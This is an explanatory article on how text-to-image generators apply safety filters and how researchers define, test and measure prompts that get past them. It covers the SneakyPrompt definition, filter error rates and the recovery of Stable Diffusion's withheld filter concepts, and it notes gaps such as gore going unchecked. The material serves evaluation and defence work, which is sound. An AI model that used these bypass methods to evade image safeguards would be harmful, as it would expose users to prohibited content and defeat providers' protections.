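# Defining safety mechanisms, adversarial prompts and bypasses for text-to-image models

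## How text-to-image systems work and where their safeguards act

A text-to-image system makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, and the image generator in ChatGPT. A model that can draw ordinary scenes can usually draw pornography or gore too, so the companies behind these systems add safeguards, and researchers test the safeguards with prompts written to get past them. The result is usually a percentage, which depends a good deal on what the tester took the safeguard to be, which pictures counted as prohibited, and who or what judged the pictures. Those choices are hard to follow without a rough idea of how the system makes a picture.

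### From prompt to picture

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks and defences, most of which involve Stable Diffusion. Given the prompt "a pet asleep on a cushion", Stable Diffusion first uses a text encoder to split the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn them into vectors (lists of numbers) called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The rest of the model receives only the embeddings, not the prompt itself.

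Next the system fills a small grid with random numbers. At this point there is no pet and no cushion, only noise. A second network, the denoising network, estimates which part of the grid is noise and removes some of it, then does the same to the result, again and again. The prompt steers every step. Through a mechanism called cross-attention, the network compares each region of the half-finished picture with each token of the prompt and draws most on the tokens that fit the region best. Stable Diffusion also makes every noise estimate twice, once with the prompt (c) and once with an empty prompt (∅), and exaggerates the difference between the two:

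ε̃ = ε(∅) + α · (ε(c) − ε(∅)), with α > 1

With α = 7, the final estimate is seven times as far from the empty-prompt estimate as the prompted estimate is. After the last step, a decoder expands the grid into the finished image.

The grid is small to reduce computation. Training a strong diffusion model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the denoising into a compressed "latent" space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the encoder, which does the compressing, is used only during training, so of the two, only the decoder runs when a user requests an image.

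Newer systems keep this design but change the components. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator whose text encoder is a multimodal language model, which handles images as well as text. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes one whose text encoder is a language model with 9 billion parameters, while the network that generates the image has 5 billion. Such encoders can probably interpret wordings that the 2022 encoder would have had trouble with, so results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

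M stands for the generator, the whole chain from text encoder to decoder. It takes a prompt p and a seed as inputs.

### The seed

A seed is the starting value from which a computer derives its "random" numbers. The same seed gives the same noise and, if the prompt and all settings stay the same, the same picture. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), an experiment that compared artists with laypeople, used four fixed seeds so that two participants who typed the same prompt would get the same four images.

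Changing the seed changes the noise from which denoising starts. The prompt about the cushion doesn't specify the animal, so one seed may give a cat and the next a rabbit. If a rule forbids pictures of dogs and cats, the same prompt and model can therefore produce a prohibited image with one seed and an acceptable one with another. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule as a harmless stand-in to illustrate its attack without showing anything offensive. The paper gives this randomness as a reason why a prompt that works once may fail later.

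A prompt therefore has a probability of producing a prohibited image, and a single trial reveals little about that probability. If the cushion prompt produces a cat one time in ten, a tester who generates one image will most likely see no cat, while a tester who generates ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) addresses this by generating ten images per prompt and reporting both the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. These shares can differ widely. If a hundred prompts each produce exactly one cat in ten images, the share of images is 10% and the share of prompts is 100%.

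Variation from the random seed averages out over a large enough set of images. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data affects unsafe output, the unsafe rate over 10,000 images hardly changed between generation seeds for a model whose training data was 1.21% unsafe. This suggests that overall rates are reliable, but it doesn't support a claim that one particular prompt works.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

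Many safeguards, and many evaluations of them, score how well an image matches a text, usually with a model called CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, and both map their inputs to vectors in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to predict which caption goes with which image. This training moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

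The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the text "a cat" has the vector (4, 3) and a picture of a cat has (3, 4), both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is (4·3 + 3·4) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A picture of a rabbit with the vector (0, 5) has a similarity to the text of 15/25 = 0.6, and a picture of a teapot with (3, −4) has a similarity of 0. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on direction.

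Adding a threshold of 0.9 turns this into an image checker that blocks the cat and shows the rabbit and the teapot. The checker that shipped with Stable Diffusion works similarly. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from its code that it compares each finished image with 17 stored concept vectors, each with its own threshold, and blacks out the image if any similarity exceeds its threshold.

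The checker measures closeness in CLIP's space, which is related to what a picture shows but doesn't always match it. Rando and colleagues ran a prompt for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit with different seeds, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, though the prompt asked for nothing explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden. They attribute this to CLIP placing pictures of Trump near the stored concept "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). The seed also determined which of the Trump pictures crossed the threshold.

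In Stable Diffusion, CLIP's text encoder also conditions the generator, and evaluators often use CLIP again to score the results. When one model does all of these jobs, its errors in one are probably correlated with its errors in the others.

### Where a safeguard can act

F denotes the safety mechanism, which is anything intended to keep prohibited images from the user. If the mechanism makes a binary decision, F = 1 means blocked and F = 0 means allowed. It can act at several stages as the system processes a request.

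In a product like ChatGPT, a chat model receives the request first and may refuse or reword it. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT declined some requests and rewrote the others, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. The image generator therefore often received a different prompt from the one the user had typed. People who tested DALL·E 3 directly through its API encountered partly different safeguards from those who tested it in ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns that the results could differ for that reason. The chat model and the image generator have since become less separate. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), image generation in GPT‑4o is part of the chat model itself.

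Before generation starts, a prompt filter can check the text against a list of words or run a classifier on it. This takes little computation, because no image is generated for a blocked prompt, but the filter has to predict from the text alone what the image would show.

Safeguards can also act inside the model. Developers can remove explicit pictures from the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3, or retrain the model so that it no longer draws a given concept. They can also leave the model unchanged and intervene while it runs. *InGuard* (2026), a framework from Alibaba, grades each prompt by its embeddings, shifts the embeddings of doubtful prompts towards a safe region, and inspects an estimate of the picture midway through denoising. When that last check stops a request, it saves 50 to 55.6% of the denoising steps. Shifting the embeddings changes the picture the user gets but produces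 no verdict, so F = 1 or 0 does not apply to that step.

An image checker can inspect the finished picture before the user sees it. Checking at this stage provides the best evidence of what the picture contains, but the system has already used the computation needed to generate it. Safeguards at different stages can also work together. When DALL·E 3's checker found a racy image, the system sent the prompt back to the generator with a flag that steered the second attempt away from such content.

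Current products combine these layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists a language model that checks requests against policy before they reach the generator, and a monitor that checks everything that goes into the generator and what comes out.

### A pass and a prohibited image

With dogs and cats forbidden, give the system the simplest possible safeguard, a prompt filter that blocks any prompt containing the word "dog" or "cat". The content rule, H, is separate from it. H = 1 means that an image is prohibited, whatever the filter did, and here that means a dog or a cat is in the picture. Four things can happen:

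| | No dog or cat in the picture (H = 0) | Dog or cat in the picture (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter lets the prompt through (F = 0)** | "a pet asleep on a cushion" gives a rabbit | "a pet asleep on a cushion" gives a cat |
| **Filter blocks the prompt (F = 1)** | "a hot dog with mustard" | "a cat asleep on a cushion" |

Both cells in the upper row have the same prompt, filter and verdict, but only one contains a picture of a cat. A tester would record two successes by counting prompts that pass the filter, but only one by counting pictures of the forbidden cat. In the lower row, the filter blocks the prompt, so there is no picture. To learn what H would have been, the tester has to switch the filter off and run the generator.

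A prompt filter can fail without the user seeing a prohibited image. If an image checker runs after the filter, the cat prompt may get past the filter, but the checker may still block the resulting image. A prohibited image can also appear when nobody has tried to fool the system. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally generated suggestive images for innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park.

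Published notation does not always distinguish the filter's verdict from what the image shows. Yang and colleagues write F(M, p) = 1 for "the generated image has sensitive content" and F(M, p) = 0 for the opposite, which treats the filter's verdict as a fact about the image. Yet their attack matters only when the verdict is wrong, with F = 0 even though the image shows the dog. Their formal definition of an adversarial prompt therefore adds a second condition on what the image shows, but a separate symbol for the content rule is cleaner.

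The share of prompts that safeguards don't block can be much larger than the share that give the user a prohibited picture. For the Images 2.5 system card, OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce violations through the full system. With the standard model (GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst), 77.0% of the prompts returned a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a prohibited picture that the user would have seen. Counting every unblocked prompt as a success would give a success rate of about 78%, some seventy times the 1.09%.

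Even with no filter, models often fail to produce the content that a direct prompt asks for. InGuard tested five current open models on the same set of pornographic prompts, derived from real images, and the share of pictures flagged as pornographic ranged from 30.5% to 76.9% depending on the model.

To train DALL·E 3's image checker, OpenAI first labelled images by whether a text classifier had flagged their prompts. This mislabelled some images, because flagged prompts could still produce safe ones. After OpenAI relabelled the data with a tool that analysed the images themselves, the checker's false alarm rate on one test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, and the share of racy images it caught in data from early users rose from 83.0% to 89.8%.

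Anyone can determine H by looking at the picture when the subject is cats, but people disagree about gore and hateful symbols, and nobody wants to look at ten thousand such images. Evaluations therefore estimate H with a judge, J, which may be a classifier, a large model or a person. The InGuard figures rely on the verdicts of one large model, and OpenAI's rely on automated labels that OpenAI acknowledges may contain errors. Even small labelling errors can change a low rate substantially. If one in a hundred of the pictures labelled safe in OpenAI's evaluation were prohibited, the share of prompts ending in a prohibited picture would be about 1.9% instead of 1.09%.

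## Describing the safety mechanism under test

A test result applies to one safeguard attached to one generator, so an evaluator starts by recording both. The description of the safeguard covers its input, its output and the point in the process at which it acts. A name is rarely enough to identify a safeguard. For example, "the Stable Diffusion filter" could mean the checker released with the model in 2022, the same checker with different concepts, or a classifier that somebody added later.

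### Filters as functions

In 2023 Yang and colleagues knew of no published classification of these filters and drew up their own. It has three types, which differ in their inputs. If s is the seed and x = M(p, s) is the finished picture, the types are:

- text-based: F(p)
- image-based: F(x)
- text-image-based: F(p, x)

A text-based filter can use a word list, a classifier, or the distance between the prompt's embedding and the embeddings of forbidden phrases. An image-based filter could be a classifier trained on pictures labelled sensitive or harmless. A decent one would allow a picture of a hot dog, even when a word list blocks the prompt. A text-image-based filter uses both the prompt and the picture. It could block a blurry drawing of a small furry animal if the prompt asked for a cat, but show it if the prompt asked for a rabbit.

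How much testing a filter needs depends on its inputs. A word list gives the same result for a prompt every time, so one submission is enough to show whether the prompt passes. An image-based filter checks one generated image, which depends on the seed, so a prompt only has some probability of passing. Yang and colleagues' notation, F(M, p), omits the seed. They also represent every type of filter as a boundary in the space of text embeddings, with the blocked prompts on one side. This works for a word list, but an image checker has no sharp boundary in that space. The swimsuit prompt about Donald Trump was blocked with some seeds and passed with others.

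Yang and colleagues class Stable Diffusion's own checker as text-image-based because it compares the picture's vector with vectors made from text. But those texts are fixed in advance, and the checker never receives the user's prompt. Its inputs therefore make it F(x), an image checker. This label is more useful to a tester because it implies that rewording a prompt can change the verdict only by changing the picture.

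Many later papers divide safety mechanisms differently, into prompt checkers, securely trained models and post-hoc image checkers. Prompt checkers are F(p) and post-hoc image checkers are F(x), so Stable Diffusion's checker now counts as an image checker. A securely trained model is a generator whose developers trained or retrained it not to draw prohibited content, a category the 2023 scheme lacks. The later scheme has no obvious category for a filter that reads the prompt and image together.

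The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) divides the field differently again, into safety filters, red-teaming and machine unlearning (retraining a model to forget a concept). It lists GuardT2I under red-teaming, which means looking for prompts that defeat a safeguard. But GuardT2I is itself a safeguard. It checks prompts by their embeddings, so it is a prompt filter in any ordinary sense. Stating a mechanism's inputs and outputs therefore identifies it more reliably across papers than labels like these do.

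The description should also include the generator. For their dog-and-cat demonstration, Yang and colleagues modified Stable Diffusion's checker to cover the two animals and placed it behind DALL·E 2, which had its own filter. Their example images are therefore results for that combination, which was never sold as a product.

### Stable Diffusion's original checker

The checker in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a good one to practise on, because its code is public and its rule fits on a line. Let v be the finished picture's CLIP vector (768 numbers), t₁ to t₁₇ the stored concept vectors, which CLIP's text encoder produced from words or short phrases, and τₖ the threshold for tₖ. Then:

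F(x) = 1 if cos(v, tₖ) > τₖ − δ for at least one k, and 0 otherwise

Normally δ is 0. The checker also stores three "special care" vectors, each with its own threshold. If the image is close enough to any of them, δ becomes 0.01 and all 17 comparisons become stricter.

The 17 thresholds in the list that Rando and colleagues compiled range from 0.18 to 0.22. A cosine of 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, can still indicate a match because CLIP's picture vectors and text vectors stay far apart even when the text describes the picture well. The thresholds make sense only with the version of CLIP for which the developers chose them (ViT-L/14), so a tester who swaps in another encoder has built a different checker.

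For example, a checker might have the concepts "dog" (threshold 0.19) and "cat" (0.22), and the special care concept "kitten" (0.20). A picture that scores 0.15 for dog, 0.215 for cat and 0.12 for kitten passes because every score is under its threshold. A second picture has the same dog and cat scores but scores 0.23 for kitten. That is over the kitten threshold, so the cat threshold drops to 0.21. The cat score is now above its threshold, and the checker blocks the picture.

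The code contained the concept vectors but not the words behind them. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they withheld the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues ran long word lists through the same text encoder and looked for matching vectors, much as one recovers a weak password. This took about a minute on a graphics card that could be rented for less than a dollar. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and guessed the other two. A list that the organisation LAION had posted elsewhere later confirmed the method and corrected the guesses. One guess had a similarity of 0.93 to the stored vector but missed that the concept referred to children rather than to people in general.

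All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, not violence or gore, and the checker let violent pictures through in response to plain requests. The special care concepts described children, but they only tightened the thresholds for the sexual concepts, so they had no effect on violent pictures of children.

An evaluator who takes the content rule H from a policy against violence and uses this checker as F will therefore find that violent pictures pass freely. This is a gap in coverage and doesn't measure how well the checker detects what it looks for. Rando and colleagues also found failures of detection, with pictures for one sexually explicit prompt getting past the checker about half the time. Fixing the coverage gap requires adding new concepts, while fixing detection requires a better detector. A success rate that pools sexual and violent prompts doesn't show which of the two failures it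 measures.

Systems also differed in what they blocked. Yang and colleagues list 11 prohibited categories for DALL·E 2, including hate, harassment and self-harm, while Midjourney blocked content unsuitable for a PG-13 film. Comparing bypass rates across these systems means little unless the prompts are limited to content that all of them tried to block.

Rando and colleagues argue from this case that developers should document their safety measures openly. Although attackers can read documentation too, and how much they know about the filter matters to a test, secrecy delayed them here by only about a minute of computing. It also left people who built applications on Stable Diffusion with no easy way of learning that its checker ignored gore.

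### Several filters, one verdict

Most products run more than one filter and block a request if any of them objects. The combined verdict is the largest of the individual ones:

F = max(F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ)

Each added filter can only change a decision from 0 (allow) to 1 (block). Misses (prohibited pictures that get through) can therefore only fall, and false alarms (harmless requests that the system blocks) can only rise. How much they change depends on whether the filters make mistakes on the same requests.

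In a hypothetical system, a prompt filter misses 20% of requests for prohibited pictures and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, while an image checker misses 10% of prohibited pictures and wrongly blocks 4% of harmless ones. If the generator always draws what the prompt requests and the two filters' errors are independent, a request for a prohibited picture gets past both with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. A harmless request gets past both with probability 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, so the system blocks 8.8% of harmless requests.

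If the errors have a correlation ρ, and m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, the chance of a double miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

With ρ = 0.5 this comes to 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08. The same formula gives the share of harmless requests on which both filters raise a false alarm, about 2.3%. Adding the two false alarm rates counts these requests twice, so the combined rate is 5% + 4% − 2.3%, or about 6.7%.

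| | Prohibited pictures let through, per 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter alone | 200 | 50 |
| Image checker alone | 100 | 40 |
| Both, errors independent | 20 | 88 |
| Both, correlation of 0.5 | 80 | 67 |
| Both, errors overlap as far as possible | 100 | 50 |

Adding the prompt filter to the image checker removes four fifths of the misses if their errors are independent, but only one fifth if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the last row, it removes none and still blocks ten more harmless requests per thousand. Correlation reduces false alarms, but that helps little if the second filter was added to catch what the first one missed.

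The prompt filter and the image checker can make correlated errors even if they share no components, because some requests are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of the prohibited requests are blatant, and the prompt filter misses 5% of these while the image checker misses 2%. The other half are subtle, and the miss rates are 35% and 18%. The overall miss rates are still 20% and 10%, so if the errors were independent across all requests, both checks would miss 2% of them. If the errors are independent only within each half, both checks miss 0.1% of the blatant requests and 6.3% of the subtle ones, which averages 3.2%.

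For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations and generated 3,112 images, of which an automated grader judged 685 to break the rules. The image layer alone would have missed 87 of these, the prompt layer alone 156, and the two together 27. If the layers' errors were independent, the two together would have missed about 20 (87 × 156 / 685). In the product's "thinking" mode, where the system reasons and uses tools before it draws, the two layers together missed 58 of 464 violating images, compared with about 56 expected if their errors were independent.

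The errors of the two layers were close to independent on these prompts, but this depends on the prompts as well as the layers. If someone searches for prompts that get past both layers, the resulting prompts are chosen because both layers missed them, so multiplying the two miss rates no longer predicts how often these prompts get through.

The card gives no figure for false alarms, the harmless requests that the two layers block. The false alarm column may matter most in ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 requests were for prohibited pictures, the invented pair with independent errors would block 98 of them and about 871 harmless requests.

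### Safeguards that return no verdict

Some safeguards never block anything, as with InGuard's shifted embeddings. Concept erasure, one way of making a securely trained model, changes the generator's weights so that it no longer draws a given thing. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) is an early example. Its method takes a copy of the denoising network and trains it to give a new noise estimate, ε′, whenever the prompt names the concept c:

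ε′(c) = ε(∅) − η · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

The estimates on the right come from the unchanged original. Ordinary guidance pushes the estimate from the empty prompt towards the concept. The minus sign reverses this push, and η sets its strength. For example, with single numbers in place of grids, if the original estimates 2 for the empty prompt and 3 for "a cat", then with η = 1 the copy learns to estimate 2 − (3 − 2) = 1 for "a cat". The trained copy is a new generator, M′.

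Safety guidance leaves the weights alone and corrects the estimate at each denoising step. In a simple form, with u as a text that describes the unwanted content:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + α · [(ε(c) − ε(∅)) − μ · (ε(u) − ε(∅))]

If the prompt and u are both "a cat" and μ = 1, the bracket is zero and the network generates an image as if the prompt were empty. If the prompt is "a teapot" instead, the subtraction mostly removes cat features, which were barely present.

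In both cases the user types "a cat asleep on a cushion" and receives a picture, perhaps of an empty cushion. An evaluator could make these cases fit the notation by setting F = 0 throughout, but then every prompt passes, and the pass rate is 100% however well the safeguard works. Setting F = 1 whenever the picture contains no cat is no better, because the prompt "a pet asleep on a cushion" would count as blocked each time it gave a rabbit, even when the original generator would have drawn one too.

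It is cleaner to record erasure as a change to the model M and to run M and the changed model M′ on the same prompts and seeds. If M generates a cat in 90 of 100 images and M′ in 12, erasure has reduced the number of images with a cat by 78. Because erasure does not block prompts, whether a prompt that brings the cat back counts as a bypass depends on how one defines success.

Prompt rewriting belongs with these. When a chat model turns p into a milder prompt R(p), the user receives M(R(p), s), again with no verdict. A refusal by the chat model is closer to F = 1, but evaluators need a rule for coding the chat model's responses. It may ask a question or offer a tamer picture instead, and because it reads the whole conversation, the same prompt may get a different response on the second turn than on the first. A picture can also be missing without a refusal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash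 Image* (2026), the model card for one of Google's image generators, warns of occasional timeouts, which an evaluator who codes every missing picture as a block will wrongly attribute to the filter.

Looking only at F gives the wrong impression of the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI reports that the model in this mode learned to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, and that 6.7% of its images broke the rules, against 22.0% in standard mode. The filters missed 12.5% of the violating images in thinking mode and 3.9% in standard mode, so thinking mode would look much weaker in a test of the filters alone. But the share of all images that were both prohibited and undetected was almost the same, at 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode. A plausible explanation for the higher miss rate is that rewriting removes the blatant requests and leaves the filters with the difficult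 ones.

The balance between blocked prompts and safe pictures also varies by subject. In the tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content ended in a block and 10.4% in a safe picture, compared with 9.2% and 90.4% for political content. In both categories, about 0.5% of prompts or fewer ended in a prohibited picture that the user would have seen. Counting only blocks would understate how much the system guards political content, though the figures don't show how many of the safe political pictures were due to safeguards and how many came from prompts that would have produced nothing prohibited anyway.

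XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, describes the same contrast between companies. It compares Google's Nano Banana Pro with Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark, where their safe rates were 52% and 40% respectively. According to the report, Nano Banana Pro alters prompts to give safer pictures, whereas Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through, often with highly toxic results once its filters fail. The description of Nano Banana Pro needs some caution, because outsiders can't tell a system that rewrites prompts from a generator trained to draw milder pictures unless the provider returns the altered prompt.

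### Closed systems

An evaluator can read Stable Diffusion's code, switch off its safety checker and fix the seed. For a commercial service, the evaluator has to base the description on what the provider publishes and what each request returns.

Providers differ widely in how much they publish about their safety mechanisms. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes language-model checks that refuse requests before they reach the generator, and a monitor that examines text, uploaded images and finished pictures. A further check examines an uploaded image and the prompt together to catch malicious edits. This is a text-image-based filter, although the 2023 scheme didn't provide for one that checks an input image. In the card, OpenAI also describes the monitor as a model that reasons about "prompt intent", but doesn't specify whether it receives the prompt when it checks the finished picture. The final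 check is F(p, x) if it does and F(x) if it doesn't.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image lists measures taken in training (filtering the data, conditional pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning) and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". It also names the kinds of content that Google's policies target, such as hate speech and sexually explicit material, but it does not give the filters' design, thresholds or error rates. An evaluator can learn little from the card beyond the fact that Google has changed M and attached some F.

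It is also not always clear which part of a system has refused a request. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a post on a Google developer forum, TKR_Josh described setting every adjustable safety filter to off and still getting stock refusals, sometimes after the model had already agreed to make the picture. Someone who replied suspected a copyright problem. One user's account does not prove how the system works, but an evaluator would face the same difficulty, because turning off the filters in a settings menu does not establish that every filter is off.

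The most serious gap concerns blocked requests. OpenAI could count 685 violating images, including those that its filters would have stopped, because it can look at images that users never see. An outsider who gets a refusal has no image to check, so H is unknown. The outsider can estimate false alarms by sending plainly harmless prompts, but can't tell how many of the other blocks were necessary. The outsider also can't measure the miss rate of a single layer, because a prompt that one layer let through and another stopped looks the same as one that the first layer stopped.

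This leaves only F for the whole system, which is 1 if the service withholds the picture on safety grounds and 0 if it returns one. F can still change during a test. OpenAI says it keeps improving its classifiers and policies, and suspends some accounts when its review for biological misuse finds a persistent pattern. Results could therefore depend on the date and perhaps on what the account has sent before.

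Model versions also change quickly. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* dates Images 2.5 to 8 September 2026 and its successor, Images 2.6, to 4 November, about eight weeks later. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the new version. A report on "ChatGPT's image filter" from that autumn therefore needs to state at least the model version, the mode, the route of access (app or API), the settings and the dates of the first and last requests.

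## The standard definition of an adversarial prompt

A common starting point for tests of these safeguards is a definition that Yang and colleagues gave in the first version of their paper, in May 2023. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The definition compares two prompts. One is the reference prompt, pᵣ, a plainly worded request for prohibited content (the paper calls it the target prompt). The other, pₐ, is the prompt under test. With M for the generator and F for the filter, pₐ is adversarial relative to pᵣ if:

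1. F(M, pᵣ) = 1
2. F(M, pₐ) = 0
3. M(pₐ) has similar visual semantics to M(pᵣ)

In words, the filter blocks the reference prompt but not the new one, and the new prompt's picture shows much the same thing as the reference prompt's would have.

"Adversarial" therefore describes a relation between two prompts. Suppose a filter blocks the words "dog" and "cat", and the generator draws a cat for "a pet asleep on a cushion". That prompt is adversarial relative to "a cat asleep on a cushion". The filter also blocks "a dog chasing a frisbee", but the pet prompt isn't adversarial relative to that one because the two pictures have little in common. Without the filter, the pet prompt isn't adversarial relative to any prompt. A published list of adversarial prompts is hard to interpret unless it also gives the reference prompts, the filter and the generator.

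An adversarial prompt must both pass the filter and produce a picture similar to the reference prompt's. "A teapot on a cushion" passes the filter, but it isn't an attack because its picture doesn't match. The reference prompt would produce a matching picture, but the filter blocks it. Yang and colleagues stress that a prompt that passes the filter is not adversarial if its picture has lost the meaning of the original.

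For their measurements on Stable Diffusion with harmless content, Yang and colleagues used a filter that recognises ten kinds of animal and blocks dogs and cats. They had ChatGPT write 100 prompts about dogs or cats, and the filter blocked 81 of them. The other 19 fail the first condition, so no prompt can be adversarial relative to them, even if the plain request produces an image of a dog. The definition covers only ways around a block, so an evaluator has to separately count the prompts that the filter failed to block.

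### The filter's verdict and the content of the picture

Yang and colleagues' notation treats the filter's verdict as a fact about the picture, which conflicts with the third condition. Read literally, the reference picture is sensitive and the new one is not, so only two nearly identical pictures on either side of the line between sensitive and not sensitive could satisfy the definition. This excludes a clear picture of a cat that slipped past the filter, which is exactly the case the definition is meant to capture.

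The paper's search procedure uses F only for the verdict, setting it to 1 when the service returns a black image or no image. If H represents the content, a successful adversarial prompt has F = 0 and H = 1, which resolves the contradiction.

Research on image classifiers had run into a similar problem. An adversarial example usually meant an input with a small change that flips the classifier's answer. In the best-known cases, people could not see the change. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use into three types by what they compare the new answer with. In the table below, h is the classifier, c the true label, x the original input and x′ the changed one. The last column translates each type to prompts.

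| Name | Condition | For a prompt that passes the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The filter blocked the reference prompt |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The reference prompt's picture is prohibited |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The new prompt's picture is prohibited |

Only the error-region definition guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the changed input, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it for that reason. The prediction-change definition leads to the same result if the classifier was right about the original input and the change did not alter the true label. Both assumptions are often reasonable for photographs. A photograph of a cat with a little invisible noise, for example, is still a photograph of a cat. The second assumption is less safe for prompts, because changing a single word, such as "cat" to "teapot", can change the whole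 subject of the picture.

The first two conditions of Yang and colleagues' definition together describe a prediction change. The third takes the place of the assumption that the true label stays the same, since the content rule should treat two pictures of the same thing alike. But "similar" pictures can have different true labels. For example, the rule prohibits cats but not rabbits, and a rabbit asleep on a cushion looks a lot like a cat asleep on a cushion.

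Later definitions test this directly. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, require a prompt to pass the filter, and the picture it produces to reach one threshold for similarity to the reference prompt and another for harmfulness. A prompt that produces a picture of the rabbit might meet the first two requirements but should fail the third. Their filter symbol has the opposite meaning to F, with 1 for a pass, which matters when comparing formulas across papers. They don't require the filter to block the reference prompt.

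The harmfulness score comes from a classifier, so it is a judge, J, not H itself. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) rejects the error-region definition for its own purposes because researchers usually have no true labels for changed inputs. Testers of image generators are somewhat better off because they can look at each picture the system returns, although judges make errors too.

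### Harmless prompts as references

The definition does not require the filter to have been right to block the original prompt. A word filter that blocks "dog" also blocks "a hot dog with mustard", but it allows "a sausage in a bun with mustard", which gives the same picture. The second prompt therefore counts as adversarial relative to the first, even though neither picture contains a dog and the user has only worked around a false alarm.

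Yang and colleagues call the reference prompt "sensitive", but formally this means only that F = 1. The problem is less likely with their own test prompts, because they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts with sexual, violent or disturbing content. It becomes serious if a tester collects reference prompts from a list of blocked requests. In the earlier example, two filters blocked 98 prohibited requests and about 871 harmless ones, so a tester who drew reference prompts at random from the blocked requests would get a harmless one about 90% of the time. Rewording the harmless ones could produce hundreds of "adversarial prompts" without producing any prohibited pictures.

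Blocking harmless requests is also a fault in a filter, but developers fix it by making the filter less strict, whereas a filter that lets banned content through needs to be stricter or better. Developers could not tell from a success rate that combined the two errors which change to make.

The tester can avoid this by checking the reference prompt against the content rule, independently of the filter. With an open model, the tester can switch the filter off and look at the pictures. With a closed service, the tester has to decide from the text whether the prompt plainly asks for prohibited content. This is easy for "a cat asleep on a cushion" but harder for prompts about injuries or nudity in art.

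### Comparing a picture with a sentence

The third condition refers to M(pᵣ), the reference prompt's picture, which an outsider can't see once a commercial service has blocked it. Yang and colleagues describe it as "censored and inaccessible" and compare the new picture with the reference prompt's text instead:

L(E(pᵣ), M(pₐ)) ≥ δ

E is a text encoder, and L is normally the cosine similarity between the text's CLIP vector and the picture's. The picture counts as similar enough if this score reaches the threshold δ, which is 0.26 in both versions of the paper.

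What 0.26 means depends on the scale. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed CLIP similarity as a way of grading image captions. They found that cosines between pictures and captions ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to spread them out:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos, 0)

A raw cosine of 0.26 is a CLIPScore of 0.65, while a CLIPScore of 0.26 is a raw cosine of 0.104. Papers use both scales, often under the same name. According to *Faster Diffusion* (2023), some papers report values around 0.3 and others around 0.75 for a similar quality of match.

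Yang and colleagues describe their score as normalised between 0 and 1, which could mean several things. If it meant (1 + cos)/2, a threshold of 0.26 would correspond to a cosine of −0.48, and almost every picture would pass. They tested thresholds from 0.22 to 0.30, which suggests their scores are close to raw cosines.

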